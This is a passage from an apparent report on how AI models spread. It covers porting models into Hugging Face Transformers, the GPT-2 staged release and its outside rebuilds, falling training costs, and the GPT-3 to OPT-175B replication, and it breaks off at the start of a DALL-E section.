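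Hugging Face's *Don't Repeat Yourself* gives two reasons for keeping each model's code separate. Outside volunteers write much of the library, and a volunteer who understands only one model can fix it without breaking a hundred others. The field also changes too quickly for anyone to know which parts future models will share. Thomas Wolf, the company's chief science officer, made a similar point in Snorkel AI's *Productionizing ML Research With Thomas Wolf* (2021), saying that new models were easy to add because the library did not force them into a common structure.

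The rule made contributions long. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, a new model rarely took fewer than 3,000 to 5,000 lines, including tests and documentation, and much of it was boilerplate. The maintainers therefore introduced modular files, in which a contributor writes only what differs from models already in the library. A program then copies in the rest and produces the usual single file.

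Hugging Face's *Add a model with modular transformers* works through Olmo 2, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, which differs only slightly from the first Olmo. Where nothing has changed, two lines are enough:

```python
class Olmo2ForCausalLM(OlmoForCausalLM):
    pass
```

The attention layer takes more work to port. Olmo 2 rescales the queries and keys (Q and K in the attention formula) to a standard size before computing the scores, and drops Olmo's step of cutting off extreme values. The contributor inherits the layer's setup code and adds two lines for the rescaling, but has to rewrite the layer's calculation. Each block of the network also applies its rescaling after attention instead of before it. The smallest change is a single line in the rescaling function, which is borrowed from Meta's Llama. Olmo 2 multiplies by the weights before rounding to a less precise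 number format, while Llama multiplies after rounding. The port has to reproduce this detail, which a paper could easily omit.

For an example with line counts, Hugging Face's *The Transformers Library* gives Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba:

| Model | Lines the contributor wrote | Lines in the generated model file |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 200 | 1,200 |
| Qwen3Moe, which uses only part of its network for each token | 400 | 1,400 |

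Maintainers review only the shorter files. By Hugging Face's measurements, the model code that people had to maintain grew by about 362 lines a day before the change and about 25 after it. The reduction is largest for models that resemble earlier ones, because anyone who invents a new kind of layer still has to write it out in full.

### Growth and same-day support

Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* (2025), published on 1 December 2025, compares the library with version 4, which first appeared as a release candidate in November 2020:

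| | Version 4 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Architectures | 40 | over 400 |
| Compatible sets of weights on Hugging Face's website | about 1,000 | over 750,000 |
| Installs per day | 20,000 | over 3 million |

Over those five years, contributors added one to three new models a week. The number of installs overstates the number of users because automated systems often install the same package repeatedly. Most of the 750,000 sets of weights must be variants, many fine-tuned by users, of the same few hundred architectures. The number of architectures is the best measure of porting, and it grew tenfold.

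New models now often work in the library on the day their developers release them. Hugging Face quotes Wing Lian of Axolotl, a fine-tuning tool, as saying that this "0-day support" is increasing. This is possible because developers can prepare the port before release, using their own code and weights. OpenAI, for example, chose to add its open-weight model gpt-oss to the library itself, which reduced the time to code to zero.

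Transformers has released a numbered version every two or three weeks on average since the first version 5 release candidate. It had reached version 5.12 by June 2026 and version 5.15 by August. Users who cannot wait for the next version can install the current development copy.

Hugging Face has also automated parts of the work. A contributor can paste a piece of a new model's code into a search tool to find the most similar code in the library. In December 2025 Hugging Face was planning software that would draft the conversion of a new model and submit it for review. Coding agents already do a lot of the porting, according to Hugging Face's *mlinter*. Their code tends to look right and run correctly but break unwritten conventions, so the company built a checker to enforce them. Porting suits agents because an agent can compare the ported model's output with the original's and keep correcting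 the code until they match.

### From Transformers to other software

Many people who use a model never run it in Transformers. Companies serving large numbers of users often choose vLLM or SGLang, which are built to answer many requests at once. People running a model on their own computer may use llama.cpp, or MLX on Apple's chips. These projects can use the Transformers code as a shared reference. Without one, each project would have to work out every new architecture from the developer's code.

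vLLM and SGLang can run the Transformers model file directly. Model files in the library call attention through a standard interface, so a serving program can substitute its own faster routine and leave the rest of the model alone. Hugging Face says that a model becomes available in these programs as soon as it enters the library. vLLM also has its own versions of many models, and these rely on the library too. The vLLM code for Olmo 2, for instance, reads Hugging Face's configuration and is compatible with its weights.

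Transformers is less closely tied to llama.cpp and MLX. MLX can read the library's weight files directly, and users can convert them to GGUF, the format llama.cpp uses. Both projects still need their own code for a new architecture, but their programmers can copy from a tested version. In a Hugging Face launch announcement, Awni Hannun of MLX says he has used Transformers as a "source-of-truth" countless times. The announcement is not a neutral source, but other projects' tools support his account. Google's MaxText, which trains models in JAX, has a converter for Hugging Face weights. MaxText's *Checkpoint conversion utilities* describes a test that runs the MaxText and Hugging Face versions of a model on the same prompts and measures how much their predicted probabilities differ.

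One good port can quickly make a model available to most users. This makes the release of weights hard to reverse, because copies in several formats soon exist on machines the developer does not control.

### Why porting speed says little about withheld models

A port starts from released weights, and usually from released code, so these dates do not show that outsiders can rebuild a new model in days. If a developer withholds the weights, the contributor has nothing to convert and no original outputs to compare with.

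OpenAI released the smallest version of GPT-2 before the full one. The library's GPT-2 code takes the number and width of the layers from the configuration, so the same code can run both. Once the smallest version was out, programmers could write code that would also run the full one, but they still did not have its weights.

Weights without code are more useful. The names and sizes of the arrays show how many layers a model has and how wide they are, but may not show the order of the operations. For example, moving the rescaling step from before attention to after it, as Olmo 2 does, need not change the size of any array.

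A model file also omits most of what went into training. In May 2019 Google released new versions of the larger BERT, for which it had prepared the training text by hiding all the pieces of a chosen word together instead of hiding pieces at random. The architecture, vocabulary and data stayed the same, yet *Smaller BERT Models* reports that the score on SQuAD rose from 91.0 to 92.8. A port of BERT could load the new weights without code changes, but someone trying to rebuild the better model would have had to know how the text preparation had changed.

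According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the code for RoBERTa, a 2019 model from Facebook, differs from BERT's only in the layer that turns tokens into lists of numbers. Facebook got better results than BERT mainly by training for longer on more text. A reader who had the BERT file already had nearly all of RoBERTa's code, but would still have needed the data and chips to train it.

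The BERT port reached Google's scores within days because Google had already done the expensive training and released the trained model. The paper-based rewrite is closer to what happens when a developer withholds a model. Its author had code early, but had no evidence that the code was correct and no trained model of similar quality.

### What rebuilders gain from the library

Rebuilding a withheld model still takes less work with Transformers, because the model usually shares most of its parts with models that others have released. Hugging Face lists where contributors can find common components. For example, the Mixtral code includes a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some parts of the network, and the Gemma 2 code includes attention that is limited to nearby tokens in some layers. A rebuilder who finds these terms in a paper can start from code that has already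 matched an original model's outputs. This leaves less room for silent errors, although the rebuilder may still connect the parts wrongly.

Reusing trained components saves even more. Google trained BERT for four days on up to 16 Cloud TPUs, but fine-tuning it for any of the tasks in its paper took at most an hour on one. When a method uses a published model as a component, as the image generator Imagen does for its text encoder, someone reimplementing the method can download that component and train only the rest. Tokenisers can be reused in the same way.

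Until recently the library offered less help with training a large model from scratch. Hugging Face says it used to concentrate on fine-tuning, and that for version 5 it had to rework the models' random starting weights and make the code suitable for splitting across many chips. A port with unsuitable starting weights can still pass the comparison of outputs, because loading the trained weights replaces them. Anyone reusing model code from an older version therefore could not assume it was ready for training from scratch.

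The amount of reusable code also varies by field. Many text models in the library borrow code from Llama, and about a dozen audio models build on wav2vec2. Hugging Face found no comparable starting point for image models, many of which still have entirely separate code. Someone rebuilding a withheld text model can therefore expect to reuse more existing code than someone rebuilding an image model.

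## GPT-2, withheld and rebuilt in 2019

An outsider who wanted to rebuild the full GPT-2 in February 2019 already had much of what they needed. The architecture was hardly new, since OpenAI described the model as a direct scale-up of its earlier GPT, with more than ten times the weights and data. OpenAI also released the smallest version, with the code for running it. The outsider still lacked the weights of the three larger versions, the training code and WebText, the 40 gigabytes of training text. OpenAI did describe WebText, however, as 8 million web pages linked from posts on the discussion site Reddit that had earned at least three points from other users.

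### Nine months of staged release

OpenAI withheld the full model because it feared people would use it to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment, admitted it was not sure it was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months. In May it settled on a staged release, publishing the versions from smallest to largest and studying the effects of each before releasing the next. It gave selected partners in AI and security research early access to the two largest versions.

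| Date in 2019 | Size of the released model | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million weights | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, a small part of WebText |
| 20 August | 774 million | Technical report, model legal agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Program for detecting GPT-2's text |

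OpenAI at first counted the three smaller models as 117, 345 and 762 million weights, and people at the time often used those figures.

Other groups' replications influenced OpenAI's release schedule for GPT-2. In May 2019, OpenAI judged that many groups could already train a model as capable as the 355-million-parameter version, and it gave the likelihood of further replication as one of its reasons for releasing that version.

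### Connor Leahy's model

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had trained a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights. He had taught himself machine learning and had never worked with transformers or Google's TPUs before the project. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) estimated that it took about 200 hours, mostly in April and May, and €600 to €800 of his own money for building the dataset and testing the code. Training was the expensive part, but Google's TensorFlow Research Cloud, which lends chips to researchers, gave him free use of a cluster without asking for formal qualifications. He believed the cluster was more powerful than OpenAI's, and he trained on it for about a week.

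TensorFlow saved him work, but it also caused him trouble. According to its documentation, a program could spread training over several TPUs if the user supplied a list of them. His program crashed when he tried this. After hours of looking for his own mistake, he read TensorFlow's source code and found that nobody had written the feature.

Leahy guessed at details missing from the paper. He did not know how OpenAI had used dropout or changed the learning rate during training, and he assumed that it had joined documents end to end with a marker between them. He could not fit the model and the Adam optimiser into the chips' memory, so he replaced Adam with Adafactor, which uses less memory. He also chose to change the sampling, drawing only on texts of at least 512 tokens 70% of the time.

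The model turned out to be much worse than GPT-2. Leahy obtained its perplexities on three standard tests with OpenAI's help and published them in *Addendum*. The last column shows the records GPT-2 had broken, as OpenAI listed them in February.

| Test (lower is better) | GPT-2 | Leahy's model | Record before GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 18.67 | 43.79 | 39.14 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 | 99 |
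| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 | 46.54 |

Leahy's model therefore fell short of the earlier records too, although some of those came from models trained on the same kind of text as the test. Leahy doubted that it was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. He had at least as much hardware as OpenAI, so he blamed his hyperparameters and other details of the training. He thought he had found the faults and could easily fix them, but he stopped before testing the fixes.

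He had planned to publish the weights on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He kept them back, partly because even a poor model might save someone computing power as the starting point for a better one. His code stayed public, along with instructions for building the dataset and a smaller model, slightly larger than OpenAI's 355-million-parameter version. The code was therefore available no more than about four months after February, but it had not yet produced a model equal to the one OpenAI had withheld.

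### OpenGPT-2 and OpenWebText

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published the weights of OpenGPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, in late August 2019. This was about six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2 and about ten weeks before it released the original model at that size. Gokaslan and colleagues wrote that they set out to replicate the largest model because OpenAI had not released it and they wanted others to be able to build on it.

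The Brown group wrote less new code than Leahy because they started from the training code for Grover, a model that writes and detects fake news. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had revealed Grover in May. The Brown group changed its code to GPT-2's simpler task of predicting the next token and left the hyperparameters largely unchanged. They also used OpenAI's tokeniser, which OpenAI had published with the small models. They estimated that the computing for one training run was worth about $50,000 at cloud prices. Google's research programme supplied it, as it had for Leahy.

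The dataset took more work. Starting from a public archive of Reddit posts and an existing program for collecting web pages, they proceeded as follows:

1. Collect the links from posts with more than three upvotes.
2. Drop links to videos, PDFs and other files unlikely to contain usable text. Drop Wikipedia too, because several tests draw on it.
3. Extract the text of each page and keep only the English.
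4. Compare documents by the short sequences they contain, and remove those with a similarity above 0.5.
5. Remove documents shorter than 128 tokens.

The group published the result as OpenWebText, so people who rebuilt GPT-2 later did not have to repeat the work. The dataset was similar to WebText, but its limits on document length were different. OpenAI had by then released 260,000 of WebText's documents, about 3% of the total, and all of them were between 40 and 1,024 tokens long. OpenWebText had a higher minimum and no maximum, because the group noticed WebText's limits too late to use them.

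Despite these differences, Gokaslan and colleagues reported "similar perplexities over most datasets". They evaluated their own model and relied on one kind of measure, and similar perplexity does not guarantee equally good writing. But they released the weights, so anyone could test the claim. If the claim is right, an equal model appeared about six months after GPT-2.

Leahy wrote his program from the paper and got a far weaker model from a comparable amount of computing, while the Brown group started with a program that had already trained a similar model well. At best, this suggests that withholding training code makes a model harder to reproduce, because the two projects also differed in their data and optimiser settings. It is consistent, though, with the evidence from porting, where starting from someone else's working code removes most of the chances for silent errors.

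Gokaslan and colleagues took their success as proof that replication needed no special expertise and that an "overwhelming number" of others could do the same, so OpenAI could not rely on the task being difficult. They added that publishing models like GPT-2 would help defenders, because such models were the best available tools for detecting machine-written text.

The Brown students were right that rebuilding GPT-2 didn't take much specialised knowledge, but they said little about the other things they had needed. Without Grover's code they would have been closer to Leahy's position, and few beginners had $50,000 of computing. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls replication impossible without the code and detailed training information, then reports that the students had done it. They were able to largely because of Grover. The AI vulnerability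 database AVID concludes more cautiously that a bad actor with enough skill and computing power could have done the same.

### Private copies and OpenAI's own account

Public release dates leave out most of the replications of GPT-2. By 20 August, before OpenGPT-2 appeared, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had publicly released a full-size model. Some had decided against it. The Grover researchers held back their larger versions at first, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its own text generator. Nvidia had already trained a version of GPT-2 with 8.3 billion parameters.

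Capable outsiders could therefore rebuild GPT-2 from the paper in six months or less. The public had no full-size model during that time partly because the people who could have released one chose not to. OpenAI had hoped to limit who would rebuild and publish GPT-2 first, and for half a year it largely succeeded. Its success depended on persuasion as well as the difficulty of the work, and it ended when one capable group disagreed with withholding the model.

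Others had released still larger language models by the time OpenAI published the full GPT-2. OpenAI's *GPT-2* (2019), the announcement of 5 November, says that the company kept to its schedule anyway to give the field a complete test case. The same announcement summarised what OpenAI and its partners had learned:

- Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, the 774-million version 6.72 and the 355-million version 6.07.
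- The Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda for their cause.
- OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text. In August the company had said that a working system would probably need 99.9% or more.
- OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat, and that motivated actors could replicate a model without any release.

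The delay allowed time for research, some of which needed early access to the unreleased model, but it did not produce a dependable defence. Judging by the Cornell figures, holding back the last version after August seems to have protected little, because the 774-million-parameter version was nearly as convincing. The staged release may explain the absence of misuse, or GPT-2 may not have been useful enough to spammers and propagandists. OpenAI leaned towards the second explanation when it said that misuse would become more likely as the output grew more reliable and coherent.

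Jack Clark, who worked on the release at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic, revisited the decision in a 2024 essay. Willison (2024) reports in *GPT-2 five years later* that Clark compared it to a problem traders face, in which a person can be right about what will happen but badly wrong about when.

### The price of a GPT-2-level model since 2019

Someone rebuilding GPT-2 today would not need donated chips. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's estimate that the original training cost OpenAI about $43,000, based on 32 TPU v3s running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. This is in line with the Brown group's figure. Karpathy's own projects provide a series of prices for the same task.

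| Date | Model | Hardware and time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2, full size | 32 TPU v3s, 168 hours | about $43,000 |
| May 2024 | llm.c, smallest GPT-2 | 8 Nvidia A100s, 1.5 hours | about $20 |
| July 2024 | llm.c, full size | 8 Nvidia H100s, 24 hours | $672 |
| 2025 | First nanochat, slightly better than GPT-2 | 8 H100s, 12 hours | about $290 |
| January 2026 | nanochat | 8 H100s, 3.04 hours | $73 |
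| March 2026 | nanochat | 8 H100s, 1.65 hours | about $40 |

Willison wrote in June 2024 that a "GPT-2 class" model cost around $20 to train. That figure was for the smallest version, which has less than a tenth of the full model's weights and which OpenAI had made public from the start. Training the full-size model cost over 30 times as much that July. Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024), a summary of Karpathy's write-up, reports his warnings that he had not perfectly tuned or stabilised the code and that his evaluations were not comprehensive.

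Each of these prices covers one successful run and excludes failed attempts and the time spent finding good settings. Volunteers have contributed much of that time to nanochat.

Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, calculates that the cost has fallen by about 60% a year. He credits better chips, software, algorithms and data, but doesn't say how much each contributed. All four changed together between 2019 and July 2024, so their contributions to that 64-fold fall are hard to separate.

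The fall in cost since then is easier to explain, because the full-size llm.c run and every nanochat run used the same kind of server. From July 2024 to March 2026, training time fell to about a fifteenth, while the server's hourly rent only fell from $28 to about $24. Almost all the saving therefore came from software, training methods and data. However, the llm.c run trained a network of GPT-2's full size, while nanochat may use any network that matches GPT-2's score.

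nanochat's *Leaderboard* breaks down most of the progress during 2026, and RepoPilot, a site with summaries of software projects, gives the time for the latest step, on 14 March.

| Main change | Hours before | Hours after |
|---|---|---|
| Faster 8-bit arithmetic in most layers | 3.04 | 2.91 |
| Larger batches | 2.91 | 2.76 |
| New training data, Nvidia's ClimbMix | 2.76 | 2.02 |
| Improvements found by an AI agent | 2.02 | 1.65 |

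The new data accounts for over half of the time saved, though Karpathy also changed the network's depth between some of these runs. He had tried three other public datasets without success before a volunteer suggested ClimbMix. The agent's improvements came in two rounds. According to Apidog, a software company, the agent tested changes on a small model that trains in five minutes, and the successful ones also worked on the larger network.

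"GPT-2 level" here means a score of at least 0.2565 on CORE, which combines 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. Scores vary by chance, and when Karpathy trained the ClimbMix version seven times with identical settings, four models beat GPT-2 and three fell short, with an average just above GPT-2's score. The tests are also weak evidence of whether the models write prose as well as GPT-2, the ability that worried OpenAI in 2019. Even so, the cost has clearly fallen, and it can be lower than the table suggests. Karpathy estimates that a two-hour run costs about $15 on spare capacity that the cloud company can take back at any moment.

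Programmers in a public contest have cut the time needed to match the smallest GPT-2's performance on one H100 server even further, from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 39.9 seconds. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists the individual steps since January 2025, most of which saved a few per cent or less. Two PyTorch upgrades saved 2.4% and 1.1%. In October 2026 Brunborg brought the record down to 6.7 seconds by giving the network a huge lookup table of which tokens tend to follow which in the training data. Because the network uses this table when it makes predictions, it is no longer a like-for-like copy of GPT-2.

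People working alone can now build models well beyond GPT-2. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, September 2026) describes a model with 3.8 billion weights, written in the evenings and trained in 43 hours on eight rented Nvidia B200 chips.

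## GPT-3 and the 23 months to an open equivalent

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, about six months after it released the full GPT-2. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and can often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its input. Training it took several thousand petaflop/s-days, while GPT-2 took tens. (A petaflop/s-day is the computing a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ calculations a second.) The Brown students had rebuilt GPT-2 with chip time worth about $50,000. Rebuilding GPT-3 would cost millions, so it is a better test of how much an outsider can reproduce from a good description.

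### What OpenAI published and withheld

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) gives several details that Leahy had had to guess for GPT-2, such as how the learning rate changed during training and how OpenAI joined documents together. GPT-3 uses GPT-2's architecture with one change, which limits attention in some layers to nearby tokens. A table lists the number of layers, their width, the batch size and the learning rate for each of eight model sizes. The largest model has 96 layers and processes 3.2 million tokens per training step. An appendix gives the settings of the Adam optimiser and the cap on the gradients.

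The paper also describes the training data:

| Source | Share of training mix | Passes through the source | Tokens available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), filtered | 60% | 0.44 | 410 billion |
| WebText2, an enlarged WebText | 22% | 2.9 | 19 billion |
| Books1 | 8% | 1.9 | 12 billion |
| Books2 | 8% | 0.43 | 55 billion |
| Wikipedia | 3% | 3.4 | 3 billion |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. To filter Common Crawl, OpenAI trained a classifier to tell its curated texts from raw web pages, then kept mostly the pages that scored well. Filtering and removing near-duplicates cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes.

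OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights, training code or dataset, and let people use the model only through a paid online service. In their paper, Brown and colleagues describe Books1 and Books2 only as "two internet-based books corpora". They say that they split the network across chips both within and between layers, but they did not publish the software that did it.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, reports that a bug left some test questions in the training data. By the time OpenAI found the bug, retraining the model would have cost too much. Anyone rebuilding GPT-3 would have to pay for a training run that OpenAI itself could not afford to repeat to correct an error.

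### Seven months to a better model, 23 to an open one

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* examines how models like GPT-3 spread from one developer to others. Ben Cottier spent about 500 hours on the research, mostly in 2022, using public sources and consulting about 30 experts, about 17 of whom had experience developing large language models. The report contains case studies of nine models, including GPT-3. Cottier counted a model as "GPT-3-like" if it predicts text, uses its whole network for every token and took at least 10²³ calculations to train, about a third of GPT-3's total. Seven of the nine qualified.

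DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3 within seven months. It finished training Gopher, which has 280 billion weights, in December 2020 but did not publish a paper about it until December 2021. It did not release the weights during the period Cottier studied. For that year, anyone who judged the delay by public announcements would have thought DeepMind was still behind.

Meta published OPT-175B, the first successful open replication of GPT-3, in May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. It had finished training the model in early January, about four months before publication. Cottier estimates that the project had lasted 78 days by then, which puts its start around October 2021, nearly 17 months after the GPT-3 paper. Until then, no one with enough money and a willingness to share the result had begun. The wait also made the project cheaper, because chips and public software improved in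 the meantime.

Cottier's estimates for the two projects, with 90% confidence intervals for the costs, are:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including trials and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

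The final training run became about seven times cheaper. Cottier attributes much of the fall to Nvidia's A100 chip, which can be up to six times as efficient as the V100 that OpenAI used. The total costs, which include earlier experiments, are much less certain than the costs of the final runs. Developers seldom report their experiments, so Cottier had to assume that the total was some multiple of the final run's cost. According to Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, the research before a final run can take ten times as many resources as the run itself.

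Cottier puts salaries for an average project of this kind at $1.7 million and computing at about 16 times as much. But finding the people was harder than the salaries suggest. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, records one participant comparing such projects to particle accelerator experiments, which also need many people with different kinds of expertise.

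### Two months in the OPT logbook

*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that OPT-175B largely followed GPT-3's published architecture and hyperparameters. Meta's engineers reused GPT-2's tokeniser and built on Megatron-LM, Nvidia's free library for training large transformers. Their remaining task was to keep 992 A100 chips working on one calculation for two months. Meta published the 114-page logbook in which the engineers on call recorded how they did it.

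Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that the system also restarted itself more than 70 times. For a manual restart, the engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last saved copy of the weights. They replaced over 100 machines this way. *OPT-175B*, a reference page on the model, dates the run from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022 and calculates that training was running for only 52% to 59% of that time. At the speed Meta reported, training would have taken about 33 days without interruptions.

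Training was also unstable. The loss sometimes shot up, and the engineers had to return to an earlier copy of the weights and continue with a lower learning rate. To save memory, OPT's weights were 16-bit numbers, a format in which very small gradients can round to zero. The software therefore multiplied the loss by a scale factor before computing the gradients, and adjusted the factor during training. Zhang and colleagues noticed that when the loss diverged, this factor tended to collapse to zero and the values in the network's last layer grew sharply, so they chose to restart from copies where the factor was still at least 1 and after which the last layer's values would shrink.

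They tried other remedies during the run:

- Lowering the cap on the gradients from 1.0 to 0.3 early in training made it more stable.
- Replacing the optimiser with a simpler one stopped the model improving, so they switched back.
- Resetting the scale factor rescued the run from some divergences but not others.
- A newer version of Megatron-LM made the last layer's values easier to control and sped up training.

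Some of the trouble may have come from Meta's own choices, since its planned peak learning rate was twice GPT-3's and its batches were smaller. But the GPT-3 paper gave no instructions for what to do when the loss diverged in the fifth week. Zhang and colleagues say that papers generally omit such details, probably because developers cannot afford to test every emergency change separately. In a talk abstract included in *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77* (Fu, 2023), Susan Zhang, one of OPT's lead developers, says that experimentation at this scale can look "rather haphazard" for the same reason.

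Meta's logbook and code made the next attempt easier because they contained practical knowledge that a group would otherwise have had to hire people for or gain from its own failed runs.

### Whether OPT-175B was equal and open

On 16 standard language tasks, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on ten and did worse on three. On the other three, both families of models gave erratic results, probably because the tests were small. OPT's average was close to GPT-3's when the models got no examples, but lower when they got one or more. Some of the gap may come from how the models were tested. On one reading-comprehension task, Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce GPT-3's published score even when they ran OpenAI's own model through its online service.

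Cottier counts two models as equally good if their scores differ by no more than 2%. OPT-175B only just qualified, scoring about 2% worse than GPT-3 on average over 14 tests. Cottier calls the threshold somewhat arbitrary and says he chose it partly because Meta had described the two models as comparable. A slightly stricter threshold would have excluded OPT-175B and lengthened the delay.

Outside the main tests, OPT-175B produced toxic text more often than GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause was the unmoderated social media posts in its training data. OPT-175B also responded poorly to direct instructions, and OpenAI had by then trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows them. Meta had therefore caught up with OpenAI's 2020 model but not with its newer work.

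Meta let anyone download the versions of OPT with up to 66 billion weights, but researchers had to apply for the full model, and its licence forbade commercial use. According to Meta (2022), more than 4,500 people and institutions had asked for access by late July 2022, and it had approved 668 in 49 countries after checking each request by hand. That July, a collaboration led by Hugging Face released BLOOM, a model of similar size that anyone could download, after training it on a French public supercomputer. In November 2022, Cottier was still 90% confident that no model available for immediate download was uncontroversially better than GPT-3. The delay was therefore probably longer than 23 months for people without a research post.

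### EleutherAI's attempt

Connor Leahy, who had tried to rebuild GPT-2 in 2019, later co-founded EleutherAI, an independent research collective that set out to replicate GPT-3. The group published a free training dataset called The Pile, which combines web pages, books, patents, film subtitles and other text. One part, OpenWebText2, is a successor to the dataset that the Brown students made for their copy of GPT-2.

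Meta later used parts of The Pile to train OPT-175B, which saved it from collecting all the data itself. But Zhang and colleagues found many duplicate documents in The Pile, and they left out some parts because these seemed to make training less stable in tests on a model with 1.3 billion weights.

EleutherAI also trained and released models of increasing size. GPT-J has 6 billion weights, and GPT-NeoX-20B, which it announced in February 2022, has 20 billion. The larger model took about 30% as much computing as GPT-3 and performed worse. Two people did most of the work. They spent almost nothing on chips, because CoreWeave, which was then starting a cloud computing business, lent them its hardware in return for help testing it. Google's research programme had supplied EleutherAI's earlier chips, as it had for both rebuilds of GPT-2, but could not provide enough for GPT-3.

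Cottier concludes that EleutherAI fell short of GPT-3 because it lacked computing power, which he attributes to CoreWeave's limited budget and a chip shortage. Sid Black, the main developer of GPT-NeoX-20B, told him that the group probably could have replicated GPT-3 with more chips. Black later estimated a 40–50% chance that the group had the necessary skill, which Cottier thought was too high.

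A participant has said instead that EleutherAI chose to stop. Both accounts could be true, because a group that depends on donated chips may decide that the next model isn't worth the effort of finding more chips. But if EleutherAI stopped mainly because it had other priorities, its record is weaker evidence that a small group could not have rebuilt GPT-3.

### How much the missing code mattered

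Cottier estimated how much time the rebuilders lost for each artefact that was withheld and saved for each that was published. The lack of public training code delayed GPT-NeoX-20B by about two months (range one to six months) and OPT-175B by about two weeks (range one to six weeks). The lack of suitable public data, and of code to prepare it, delayed EleutherAI by about another four weeks. EleutherAI saved about a month by copying GPT-3's published hyperparameters instead of searching for its own.

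These figures are Cottier's own judgements, and he warns that many could be wrong by a wide margin. If they are even roughly right, withholding the code accounted for very little of the 23 months. That supports the critics' claim that withholding code does little to stop a capable actor, but it contradicts their assumption that missing code was what kept readers from reproducing the capability. Cottier judged that the main obstacle was access to computing power, followed by access to engineers who knew how to train very large models.

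Money and skill could partly replace each other. Cottier estimates that a developer with about $2 million for computing would have needed the talent and hardware of the top three to seven laboratories, because that budget allowed few mistakes. With about $10 million, four people with a combined two years of relevant experience might have succeeded. His data would not include secret projects, but he was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model from the first two years came from a company that did machine-learning research and had more than $10 million, or from a partnership with such a company.

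### Routes of spread and delayed papers

Cottier distinguishes several routes by which a model can spread. Three of them account for most of the GPT-3 story:

- Replication means training a new model from random weights with an identical architecture and getting scores within 2% of the original's.
- Incremental research means changing an existing method a little and getting a comparable or better model.
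- Open publication means that the developers make a model, or let others make it, publicly available.

Before OPT-175B, developers got GPT-3-like models through incremental research. Cottier found nine such models, and none of their developers made the weights widely available. Companies that could have copied GPT-3 usually had more reason to build something larger, or something that worked better in Chinese or Korean, than to match it. A count of exact copies would therefore miss most of the groups that had caught up. Meta's replication then made open publication the main way to get such a model, because more people could soon download OPT-175B than had ever built a comparable model.

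Published tools and data helped developers build models like GPT-3, even when existing models stayed private. OPT-175B, GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM all drew on Megatron-LM, and the first two also drew on The Pile. Cottier calls this a "diffusion cascade", in which the spread of parts speeds up the spread of whole models. A developer who wanted to slow it would have to withhold tools, datasets and method details as well as weights, and persuade others to do the same.

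Cottier argues that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips to build a model like GPT-3, but did not know that such models were so useful or that making them larger brought predictable gains. His best guess is that GPT-3 brought forward their work on larger language models by six months, with a range of one to 18 months. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on Gopher, told him that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push", although DeepMind had already begun this work. A former Google engineer, however, found GPT-3 impressive but not surprising.

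If the valuable information was that GPT-3 existed, the date OpenAI announced it mattered more than whether it also released the code. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier, and DeepMind the Gopher paper nine months earlier. Both companies seem to have waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. Cottier, who favours limiting the spread of such models, thinks the two delays probably slowed other developers significantly, but he did not estimate by how much. The effect should have been largest for laboratories that could start as soon as they saw the result. EleutherAI would have gained less from an earlier paper because it would still have had to wait for chips.

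## DALL-E, Imagen and their open reimplementations

A text-to-image model draws a picture from a written description. OpenAI announced one called DALL-E in January 2021 and a successor, DALL-E 2, in April 2022. Google announced Imagen in May 2022. Each company described its method but withheld the full trained model. One programmer started public rebuilds of all three models, each on the day it was announced, but other groups took about six months to a year to release trained versions.

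### DALL-E's design and partial release

OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021), the announcement of 5 January, describes the model as a 12-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. It predicts tokens one after another, as GPT-3 does, but most of the tokens stand for parts of a picture. Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, gave the details seven weeks later:

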